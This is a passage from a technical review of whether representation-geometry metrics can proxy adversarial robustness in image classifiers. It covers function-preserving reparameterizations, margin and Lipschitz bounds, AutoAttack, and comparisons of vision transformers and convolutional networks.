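**Dominant directions.** Normalising by spread does not make class separation a reliable measure when one direction varies far more than the rest, as seems to be the case in GPT-2. Suppose two classes have means 2 units apart and a spread of 1 within each class, a ratio of 2. Now add a coordinate that is unrelated to the classes and has a standard deviation of 20. The total spread becomes $\sqrt{1+400}\approx 20$ and the ratio drops to 0.1, even though no prediction changes if the final linear map gives the new coordinate zero weight.

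Researchers who look for shared geometry tend to first reduce the influence of directions with unusually large activations. Radwan rescales the features, and Huh and colleagues cap the largest activations before looking for neighbours. A robustness proxy computed on unprocessed representations would still include these directions at full strength. Rescaling every direction to equal variance creates a different problem, because it gives minor noise as much weight as the features that separate the classes. Researchers can't use the model's outputs to determine which scaling is right, because a later layer can exactly undo a rescaling, leaving every output unchanged.

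## Mathematical results on what a metric may depend on

A function-preserving reparameterization changes a network's weights and internal representations but leaves every output the same, as when a later layer undoes a rescaling. It cannot affect robustness, because both versions of the network give the same logits for every image, including perturbed ones, and a gradient-based attack takes the same steps on both. If a metric scores the two versions differently, the difference does not reflect robustness.

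### The same function with different distances

Take a classifier whose last step is $z = Wh + b$. Choose any invertible matrix $D$, replace the features $h$ by $Dh$, and replace $W$ by $WD^{-1}$. Then

$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) + b = Wh + b,$$

so every logit is the same as before. Distances are not. The squared distance between two representations $u$ and $v$ was $(u-v)^\top(u-v)$ and becomes $(u-v)^\top D^\top D\,(u-v)$. Their dot product goes from $u^\top v$ to $u^\top D^\top D\,v$, which changes angles too. All distances survive only if $D^\top D$ is the identity, meaning that $D$ is a rotation or a reflection. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, concludes that angles and nearest neighbours belong to a choice of coordinates and not to the model's function.

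Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, turns this into a validity requirement. Let the rows of $X$ be the representations of a set of inputs. A statistic $T$ that someone interprets as a property of the model's function must satisfy

$$T(XR) = T(X)$$

for every change of coordinates $R$ that the architecture can absorb without altering its outputs. Meeting the requirement does not make a metric good, since a metric that gives every model a score of 7 meets it.

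A small example shows how badly a reasonable-looking metric can fail. Suppose the features $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ belong to class A, the features $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ belong to class B, and the output reads only the first coordinate. Measure separation as

$$\frac{\text{distance of class centres from the overall centre} - \text{spread within classes}}{\text{the larger of the two}}.$$

The class centres are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, each at distance 1 from the overall centre, and every point lies at distance 1 from its own class centre. The score is 0. Multiplying the second coordinate by a constant does not change the function, because the output does not depend on that coordinate.

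| Factor on second coordinate | Centre distance | Spread | Score on features | Score on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | −0.9 | 1 |

The same classifier can therefore score anywhere from nearly 1 to nearly −1, depending on the scale of a feature it does not use. The score is always 1 when computed on the logits, because both members of a class get the same logits and the spread is zero. If Song and colleagues compute RDI on logits, a change of feature coordinates cannot change RDI either.

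Logits are also ambiguous, though less so, because adding the same amount to all the logits of an input leaves its probabilities unchanged. If the logits in the example are $(h_1, -h_1)$, adding $10h_2$ to both changes the score from 1 to −0.9. Subtracting each input's average logit before measuring distances brings the score back to 1.

### Which changes each architecture permits

An extra linear layer can apply any invertible $D$. If the architecture is fixed, the neighbouring layers must absorb the change, and which changes they can absorb depends on their activation functions and normalisation.

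**ReLU networks.** Classic convolutional networks such as ResNets use the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$, which satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(at)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for any positive $a$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $a$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $a$ therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, as does renumbering the neurons. Rotating the features generally does change the output, because a rotation mixes features and ReLU acts on each one separately.

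The rescaling in the four-point example is one of the permitted changes. ReLU features cannot be negative, but adding 1 to both coordinates of each point gives $(2,2)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,0)$ with the same distances, and the rest of the example still holds.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) showed that, for networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes reduces to combinations of scaling features, duplicating them and adding new ones whose effects on the output cancel. Networks with more spare neurons allow more of these changes. The team built networks that compute exactly the same function but whose tables of dot products between the hidden representations of inputs are nearly uncorrelated.

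**Transformers with RMSNorm.** In a transformer, the skip connections carry a running vector for each token from block to block, called the residual stream. Many recent language models normalise it with RMSNorm before each block reads it:

$$\mathrm{norm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{\sqrt d\,x}{\|x\|},$$

where $d$ is the width and $\gamma$ holds one learned gain per coordinate. A rotation leaves the length $\|x\|$ alone. After moving the gains into the next weight matrix, one can rotate the whole stream in any way and undo the rotation wherever a block reads from it. Stretching one coordinate is a different matter, because it changes $\|x\|$ by a different factor for each token, and no fixed weight matrix can compensate. Doubling the whole stream is harmless, since the normalisation divides the factor out again (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Ratios of distances in the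 stream are therefore well defined, although the distances themselves have no fixed unit.

**Transformers with LayerNorm.** The original vision transformer and some language models, such as Pythia, use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates. A rotation is permitted only if it preserves that average, so it must leave the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ fixed. In a model of width 768, this allows any rotation of the other 767 dimensions. Because LayerNorm removes any component along the all-ones direction, changing the weights to add any amount along it would alter distances in the residual stream without changing the model's output. A metric should therefore subtract each vector's average from its coordinates before comparing distances.

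The same metric can thus be well defined for one family and arbitrary for another:

| Quantity | After rescaling one ReLU feature | After rotating an RMSNorm stream |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios of distances | change | same |
| Ratios of distances, with each feature first scaled to unit variance | same | change |
| Effective rank | changes | same |
| Differences between logits | same | same |

Two uncorrelated ReLU features of equal variance have an effective rank, measured by the participation ratio, of 2. Scaling one of them tenfold lowers it to 1.02 without altering the network's function. Comparing a ResNet's effective rank with a language model's therefore means comparing a number that depends on arbitrary feature scales with one that, in the residual stream, does not.

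ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, but it uses LayerNorm and an activation that does not commute with rescaling, so the dividing line is not exactly between convolution and attention. It also matters where the features are measured. The final normalisation in a transformer multiplies each coordinate by its gain, and the output matrix maps the result to logits. Multiplying one coordinate's gain (and any learned offset) by 10 and dividing the matching column of the output matrix by 10 changes no logit, though a model that reuses its output matrix to embed tokens cannot be rescaled this way. The scale of features taken after the final normalisation can therefore be as arbitrary as that of ReLU features. These features are also the penultimate layer, where people most often compute class separation.

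Whitening removes the ambiguity in every family. It transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance in all directions, which makes the distances between them the same for every invertible $D$. Cain suggests it as a standard choice of coordinates. But the whitened score can still count a coordinate that the classifier ignores. In the four-point example, the features already have equal variance, so the whitened score is 0 whatever the scaling, even though the logits separate the classes perfectly.

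### Experiments that change coordinates and keep the function

How much the feature geometry changes in practice depends on the transformation. Cain took a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden features by an invertible matrix, and adjusted the output weights to compensate. All predictions stayed the same, and no logit changed by more than about 0.000015. The cosine similarity between pairs of inputs changed by 0.133 on average. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average change was 0.050.

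Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after, dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists. The average was 0.72 in both networks, which means that the two lists shared about 8.4 of their ten entries. About 16% of neighbours therefore changed, not 28% as Cain reads the result. More neighbours changed when the matrix stretched directions more unevenly. When the most stretched direction grew 20 times as much as the least stretched, 37% of inputs in the convolutional network got a different nearest neighbour.

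These matrices were more general than those a ReLU network can absorb by itself. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, used only per-neuron rescaling, which a ReLU network can absorb exactly, on three large convolutional classifiers (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet). None of the eight standard similarity measures that returned a value rated the original and rescaled networks as exactly the same. Most such measures, including CKA, are designed to be unaffected by rotations, but rescaling individual neurons is not a rotation.

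For language models, Karasan studied parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components of a representation are real. It shuffles each coordinate separately across tokens, which destroys correlations between coordinates, and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled data. The count depends on the axes. If all the variation lies along one coordinate axis, shuffling leaves the variance unchanged, so the component does not exceed the shuffled data and the count is 0. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, the same variation is split between two coordinates. Shuffling then breaks the correlation between them, the largest shuffled variance falls to about half, and the count is 1.

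Karasan rotated the residual streams of five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, using only rotations that each model permits, and checked that the generated tokens stayed the same. In the cleanest test, on the four RMSNorm models, 1,141 of 1,200 component counts changed even though the variances of the principal components did not. In the main experiment, counts were typically near 39 and the median change was only 2.

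Karasan used the selected components to classify whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Rotation changed a median of 26% of these classifications, while repeating the analysis with new random shuffles changed none of 1,200. Two alternative scores that rotation cannot affect were about as good at the task. Their median areas under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) were 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for the selected components. These results are evidence of how unstable a measurement can be, but only indirect evidence about robustness metrics, because the task involved retrieval rather than attacks.

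The argument extends to metrics computed from weights alone, without data. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, first note that multiplying the first weight matrix of a two-layer ReLU network by $b$ and the second by $1/b$ changes no output, but can make any metric based on the size of a layer's weights arbitrarily large or small. This rescaling does not affect one popular metric, the exponent $\alpha$ of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. The metric's proponents regard values from 2 to 6 as a sign of a well-trained layer.

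To test $\alpha$, Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced one layer at a time with fresh random weights. Only some layers tolerate this with little loss of accuracy. Across such replacements, the rank correlation between $\alpha$ and accuracy was 0.006 for a ResNet-34, −0.036 for a vision transformer, −0.038 for GPT-2 and −0.134 for GPT-2 Large. The vision transformer often kept its accuracy with $\alpha$ far outside the recommended range, while the ResNet often fell to chance accuracy with $\alpha$ inside it. This evidence is weaker than a proof, because randomising a layer preserves the function only approximately, and only for the tolerant layers, but it shows that $\alpha$ fails to track accuracy in all three architecture families.

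### Coordinates that training selects

All these experiments altered a network after training. A defender of geometric proxies can reply that nobody deploys a network with one feature arbitrarily scaled up tenfold. Training starts from standard random weights and usually penalises large weights, so the coordinates it reaches may be far from arbitrary.

There is good theory behind this reply. Consider a ReLU neuron with incoming weights of length $p$ and outgoing weights of length $q$. Rescaling it by $a$ gives a total squared weight of

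$$a^2p^2 + \frac{q^2}{a^2},$$

which is smallest when $a^2 = q/p$. A penalty on squared weights therefore selects one scale out of all the equivalent ones. In the four-point example, the second coordinate has no outgoing weight, so the penalty drives its incoming weights to zero as well. The useless feature disappears and the separation score becomes 1, the same as on the logits. Theiss and colleagues prove a general version for networks with one hidden layer. Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute a function fixes the geometry uniquely and weights each feature by its contribution to the output.

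In practice, training does not reliably produce the same solution. When Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on the XOR problem from random starting weights, gradient descent produced six distinct solutions. These fell into two families that compute different functions but agree on the task, and dot products between inputs in one family were nearly uncorrelated with those in the other. Trained networks can also retain properties of their starting weights. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that $\alpha$ after training correlated with $\alpha$ before it. When they held $\alpha$ fixed throughout training, networks reached similar accuracy whether it was between 2 and 6 or between 18 and 20.

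Some evidence favours features in their trained coordinates. Armenta compared two inputs for detecting adversarial images given to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. One was the network's penultimate features, and the other was a "knowledge matrix", which records how much each pixel contributes to each logit and depends only on the function near the input. The penultimate features performed better with five of six detectors and against all 16 attacks, even though rescaling can distort them. But a detector works on one network whose coordinates never change, while comparing networks requires coordinates that mean the same thing in each.

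*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (Krishnagopal, 2026) uses a measure that is unchanged by rotations but not by other invertible maps. Krishnagopal therefore interprets its values only in the network's training coordinates and uses it to follow representations through training. Successive checkpoints of one network share these coordinates, but a ResNet and a language model do not. Their training also differs in initial weights, optimiser, weight penalty and normalisation, all of which could affect the scale of features.

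The reply therefore supports the limited claim that a metric that fails the validity requirement may still rank models well if they share an architecture and a training recipe. Experiments can test this claim. The reply gives little support to comparing raw scores between model families.

### The margin bound

Passing the validity requirement is not enough, because robustness also depends on how quickly the outputs change as the input moves. Margin bounds combine the two. The margin of an input $x$ with correct label $y$ is the gap between the correct logit and its strongest rival,

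$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} f_j(x).$$

Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, gives a short proof of how far such an input is from any error. Suppose that, within distance $r$ of $x$, moving the input by a distance $t$ changes each gap $f_y - f_j$ by at most $Lt$. The number $L$ is a local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steep the gap can be. After a perturbation $\delta$,

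$$f_y(x+\delta) - f_j(x+\delta) \;\geq\; m(x) - L\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as $\|\delta\| < m(x)/L$, and then the correct class still has the highest logit. The prediction is therefore safe against every perturbation smaller than

$$\min\left\{r,\ \frac{m(x)}{L}\right\}.$$

If the margin $m(x)$ is 4 and the gaps between the correct logit and its rivals change by at most 8 per unit of distance, the safe radius is at least 0.5, provided the limit of 8 holds out to that distance. If we know only that each logit changes by at most $L_f$ per unit, the bound becomes $m(x)/(2L_f)$, because the correct logit can fall while a rival rises.

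This ratio satisfies the validity requirement. Changing feature coordinates does not change the logits, so the margin and its steepness stay the same. Multiplying all logits by 10 multiplies both by 10, so the ratio does not change.

The distance must use the same norm as the attack budget. Khazem's proof uses Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore does not guarantee safety at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

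The bound also shows what feature distance contributes. If $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the output weights of two classes, the representation $h(x)$ lies at distance $(f_y-f_j)/\|w_y-w_j\|$ from the boundary between them. If the layers before the output stretch input distances by at most $K$, then an attacker must move the input by at least

$$\frac{\text{distance from } h(x) \text{ to the boundary}}{K}.$$

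A proxy that measures only how representations are arranged estimates the numerator and leaves out $K$.

Clean representations cannot reveal $K$, however one measures them. Suppose the only inputs in a dataset are $x=1$ and $x=-1$, and two classifiers answer with the sign of

$$h_1(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_2(x) = x + 2\sin(20\pi x).$$

The sine is zero at both inputs, so the two classifiers have identical representations, outputs and margins on all the data. Any score computed from those values, including one computed on the logits, is the same for both. But an attacker has to move the input from 1 to 0 to reach the first classifier's boundary, while moving it from 1 to 0.99 changes the second classifier's answer. Sensitivity does distinguish the two, because the slope of $h_1$ is 1 and the slope of $h_2$ reaches about 127. The bound therefore guarantees radii of 1 and 0.0079 respectively,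 and the true distances to an error are 1 and about 0.0083.

The bound is seldom this tight in real networks. It gives a lower limit on the safe radius, and the steepest direction near an image may not lead to an error, so a low ratio doesn't prove that a network is weak. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for plain feedforward networks. Khazem instead estimates sensitivity by adding random noise to the input and averaging how much the logits change. This takes little compute, but an average over random directions can miss the one steep direction an attacker would find, so the resulting ratio no longer guarantees a minimum safe radius.

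### Sensitivity of convolution and attention

Known results do not provide a fixed factor by which one family of layers is less sensitive than another. If they did, researchers could use it to correct a distance-based score.

A convolution is a linear map, so its Lipschitz constant does not depend on the input and equals its spectral norm, the most that the map can stretch any input. Luo (2025) reviews such results in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*. ReLU has a constant of 1. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. A residual block, which uses a skip connection to add a function's output to the block's input, has a constant of at most 1 plus that function's constant.

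These products can grow very large. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, each of which adds its input to the output of a residual branch. If every branch has Lipschitz constant 1, the bound is 2 for each block and $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ for the stack. This bound assumes that every block stretches the same perturbation as much as it can. Trained networks need not do this, so the stack's true constant may be far smaller.

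Self-attention is harder to bound because its mixing weights depend on the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A one-dimensional case shows why. Let three tokens have values 0, 10 and −10, and let the first token's output be the average of all three, weighted in proportion to $e^{x_1x_j}$. At $x_1=0$ the weights are equal and the output is 0. Raising $x_1$ by a tiny $\delta$ shifts weight from −10 towards 10 and moves the output by

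$$\frac{\delta + 10(1+10\delta) - 10(1-10\delta)}{3} = 67\delta.$$

With tokens at 0, 100 and −100, the factor is 6,667. Sensitivity grows with the square of the token size and has no upper bound.

Normalisation puts a limit on this. RMSNorm and LayerNorm keep the vectors entering attention within a fixed size $R$, set by the learned gains and offsets. For $n$ such vectors, Castin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a single attention head, which Luo writes as

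$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

Here $V$ is the matrix applied to the tokens before averaging, and $A$ combines the two matrices that determine the attention weights. For a fixed $R$, the bound grows like $\sqrt n$. Castin and colleagues show that this growth rate is tight for moderate lengths, and that similar bounds hold for the masked attention in decoder-only models. They measured slower growth, about $n^{1/4}$, in BERT and GPT-2 on ordinary text. Growth reached $\sqrt n$ on attention inputs that they constructed to produce it.

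Sequence length thus makes sensitivity differ between vision transformers and language models, even though they share the same kind of layer. A vision transformer with 196 patches and a class token always has $n=197$, while a language model may process 10,000 tokens. All else equal, going from 197 to 10,000 multiplies sensitivity by about 2.7 at the rate measured on ordinary text and by about 7 at the worst-case rate. A convolution's constant does not depend on the particular input in a comparable way.

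The margin bound is also less useful for language models because attackers replace or append whole tokens. Replacing a token may move its vector farther than any safe radius, and appending tokens changes the length of the input rather than moving the original vectors.

Chen (2024), in *Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?*, compares the architectures directly and concludes that attention is smoother than convolution and therefore more robust. The theoretical part derives upper bounds for layers with random weights, where a parameter $\sigma$ controls the size of the weights. For one typical setting with $\sigma = 0.05$, the bounds are of order 0.74 for attention and 15 for convolution. But a lower upper bound does not imply a lower true value. The attention bound also grows with the sixth power of $\sigma$ and the convolution bound with its square root, so doubling $\sigma$ to 0.1 reverses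 their order, giving about 47 for attention and 21 for convolution.

The experiments use a related score, TopoLip. It summarises the shape of each layer's outputs, measures the distance between the summaries of neighbouring layers, and reports the largest relative change in that distance. Lower scores are supposed to mean greater robustness. Among three vision transformers and three ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the largest vision transformer had the lowest score, 0.82, against 1.45 to 2.29 for the ResNets. Under five kinds of image corruption, it lost an average of 47 percentage points of accuracy, with a range of 45 to 51. The ResNets lost 34 to 37 points on average, and the two smaller vision transformers lost 20 and 25. The model with the lowest TopoLip score was the least robust of the six to these corruptions, which were not chosen adversarially.

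## Attack tests as the standard of comparison

Researchers check a geometric proxy by comparing its scores with attack results. This check works across architectures only if the attack results are comparable. If an attack is weak against vision transformers, they will look more robust than they are, and a proxy that scored every model correctly would appear wrong. Researchers can at least test convolutional networks and vision transformers on the same images with the same limit on pixel changes. Even so, they have disagreed since 2021 about which family is more robust.

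### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because PGD, which follows the gradient of the model's loss, can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. They blame its fixed step size and its usual loss, the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image is

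$$(p_y-1)\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla z_i.$$

If a two-class model's correct logit leads by 4, the wrong class has a probability of 0.018 and the gradient is large enough for PGD to follow. Multiplying both logits by 100 changes no decision, but it raises the lead to 400 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about $10^{-174}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The whole gradient is then zero and PGD has no direction to follow, so the model seems robust although it is as easy to fool as before. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients had vanished at almost every pixel. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

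Their replacement is the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Shifting all the logits, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves this loss unchanged.

AutoAttack combines four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
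2. Auto-PGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at a chosen wrong class, with nine such classes per image.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
4. Square Attack, a random search that queries the model up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The attacks have different weaknesses, so a defence that stops one often fails against another. Croce and Hein tested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Song and colleagues validated RDI against weaker attacks than these four.

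AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound is looser for some designs than for others. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a lower figure when another attack has beaten AutoAttack. For most ordinary networks, the two figures are the same or nearly so. But a CIFAR-10 model with an extra operation that sparsifies its features falls from 75.28% to 73.10%, and a network containing a neural differential equation falls from 71.28% to 64.20%. The transformers on the list have no lower figure, which may only mean that nobody has attacked them as hard.

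### The dispute over vision transformers

Early comparisons mostly favoured transformers. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) attacked undefended models by changing each pixel by at most one grey level. Among models trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, transformers withstood the attacks better than ResNets of the same size. Among models pre-trained on 12.8 million images, ResNets did better against FGSM and transformers against PGD.

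In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that such studies had compared unlike models, such as a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters and a transformer with 86 million. They compared the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 epochs. Clean accuracy was 76.9% for the ResNet and 76.8% for the transformer. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, the transformer's accuracy was 22.1% and the ResNet's was 17.8%. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, both scored zero.

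Bai and colleagues compared them at that budget using adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify perturbed images by attacking its training images. The transformer then scored 35.50% under AutoAttack and the ResNet 26.41%. But when they replaced the ResNet's ReLU activation with GELU, the smooth function that transformers normally use, the ResNet scored 35.51%, or five more of the 50,000 test images than the transformer.

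The two models still had different training recipes. Each trained with its own recipe, the transformer and the ResNet with GELU both scored 40.3% under a 100-step PGD attack. Training the transformer with the ResNet's recipe lowered its score to 31.9%, about eight points below the ResNet's. The transformer's optimiser made the ResNet's adversarial training collapse. A fair comparison seems to require the best recipe for each architecture, but researchers can't tell when they have found it.

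On shifted data, the transformer kept its advantage over the ResNet trained with the best recipe Bai and colleagues could find. It scored 12.2% against 6.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and 13.0% against 10.8% on images with altered textures. Training the ResNet to imitate the transformer's outputs did not close the gap, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. However, Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out that ImageNet-A's makers used a ResNet-50 to select the images, so the test may be biased against ResNets.

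*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion on both counts. With comparable model sizes and aligned training, it found transformers more robust to attacks and convolutional networks more robust to natural noise. Even when training is aligned, the remaining choices can evidently reverse the result.

Later work showed that small design changes can affect robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein compared vision transformers with ConvNeXts. Replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with convolutions considerably increased robustness. ConvNeXts with this change were the most robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks across a range of model sizes. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) modified only convolutional networks. They raised a ResNet-101's accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet from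 39.78% to 46.26% by adjusting its depth, width, first layer and residual blocks.

Convolutional networks had long held the records on CIFAR-10. In the 2025 paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers on the same 50 million synthetic images used to train a leading convolutional network. After 2,000 epochs, their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, scored 71.31% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the convolutional WRN-70-16. With 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so this is close to a tie. Their headline figure of 74.97% comes from a larger transformer trained for 10,000 epochs, which is more training than any convolutional network in the comparison had.

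On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, a convolutional network leads with 73.71% robust accuracy, and the highest-placed transformer is 44th with 57.58%. That ranking mostly reflects what people have trained and submitted. The leader used 300 million synthetic images, while no synthetic images are listed for the transformer. Wu and Song's models are not on the list.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report recent figures for four adversarially trained ImageNet models at a budget of 4/255:

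| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | convolutional | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The two families alternate in the ranking. The two large models differ by 2.2 points, and each score, measured on 1,000 images, has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The ResNet also had a shorter training schedule than the other three models.

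The evidence up to late 2026 therefore does not show a general advantage for either family against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. No accepted theory settles the question either, and *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the existing comparisons as largely empirical. This helps in validating a proxy, because if robust accuracy shows no consistent gap between the families, a proxy that consistently scores one family higher is probably responding to something else.

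### What can distort a comparison

Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in one transformer's training data. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% when it was trained only on CIFAR-10's own images and 73.77% when 90% of the images were synthetic. Training data can therefore change accuracy by about 17 points without any change in architecture. The best share was 90% for this transformer and 80% for WideResNets, so training both on the same mixture slightly favours one of them.

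Wu and Song's adversarial training has a parameter, $\beta$, that trades clean accuracy for robustness. The best value was 3 for their transformer, while earlier work had found 5 best for WideResNets. The transformer reached only 75% clean accuracy with the usual optimiser for WideResNets, but 94% with a newer one. The newer optimiser raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%.

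Larger models tend to be more robust, but models can be matched for size in more than one way, such as by parameter count or by arithmetic operations per image. ViT-B/2 has about a third of WRN-70-16's parameters but needs 56% as many operations per image. Matching them on parameters would therefore give the transformer more computation than matching them on operations.

A model cannot have higher robust accuracy than clean accuracy, so a poor classifier scores badly even if attacks add few errors. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case. It reports attacks on medical images in which the attacker knew the model's weights, with success rates of at least 99.5% against vision transformers and 79.6% to 99.5% against convolutional networks. But the models were trained on ImageNet without fine-tuning on the medical labels, and the success rates count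 every input that was misclassified after the attack. Many of those inputs were probably misclassified before the attack too, so the gap is weak evidence that the two families differ in robustness.

The same $\ell_\infty$ budget allows a larger total change to a larger image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 6.1. At 384 by 384 pixels, the distance is 10.4, and a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches processes 576 patches instead of 196. Bhojanapalli and colleagues left their largest transformer out of the attack tests because its input resolution differed from that of the other models.

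**Attacks that suit one architecture.** Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that transformers looked worse relative to ResNets under FGSM than under PGD. They suspect the cause is the transformer's first layer, which processes each patch as a whole and so leads a single-step attack to produce a pattern coordinated over a large area. When they rotated and shifted images instead, transformers with 16-pixel patches did about as well as comparable ResNets, while those with 32-pixel patches did much worse. One attack can be much harder to withstand than another even at the same nominal budget, as in the small networks described earlier.

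Reusing one set of attacked images for every model is even more misleading, so each model needs an attack computed against it. Perturbations that Bhojanapalli and colleagues computed against a ViT-B/16 lowered a ResNet-101's accuracy by only 2.5 points, and perturbations computed against the ResNet lowered the transformer's by 0.4 points. Testing both models on images attacked using the ResNet would therefore make the transformer look almost immune.

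The scale of a model's logits depends on its training, so an attack that is sensitive to that scale can be weaker against one model family than another. Croce and Hein ran the same PGD attack with two losses on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the DLR loss. This 4.37-point difference is larger than the gap between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

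### Effective robustness

Some of the differences in clean accuracy can be removed statistically. Across many models, accuracy on shifted images tends to rise in a straight line with accuracy on ordinary ones. Effective robustness is how far a model lies above that line:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

The baseline $\beta$ (unrelated to the training parameter above) is the shifted accuracy predicted from clean accuracy alone. If $\beta$ is 60% for a model whose actual shifted accuracy is 65%, the model's effective robustness is 5 points.

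The same idea can be applied to the four ImageNet models in the table. A line through ResNet-101 and Swin-L predicts 50.7% robust accuracy for ViT-B/16, which scored 49.7%, and 60.2% for ConvNeXt-L, which scored 60.1%. Among these models, architecture explains little or none of the difference in robust accuracy once clean accuracy is accounted for. Four models are too few to establish a baseline, though, and clean accuracy does not always predict robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues' ReLU and GELU ResNets had nearly the same clean accuracy, 66.8% and 67.4%, but their robust accuracies differed by nine points.

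A baseline also depends on the training data of the models used to fit it. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) provides an example, although the paper does not present it as one. It compared two vision transformers of the same size and patch width, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other, CLIP, trained to match images with captions. Both classified 87% of unshifted images correctly, but at the strongest shift the ImageNet model scored 69% and CLIP 81%.

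CLIP would have high effective robustness against a baseline of ImageNet-trained models, but might have none against a baseline of models trained like CLIP. In a comparison with a ResNet trained on ImageNet, CLIP's advantage would look like an effect of the transformer architecture. Effective robustness can therefore correct for clean accuracy only if the models have similar training data or each kind of data has its own baseline.

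The slope of the line also varies. Across 16 ImageNet-trained models, Dünkel and colleagues found slopes between about 0.5 and 2.5, depending on the type and strength of the shift. At those slopes, a two-point lead in clean accuracy predicts a lead of about one to five points on shifted images.

### Rankings that change with the shift

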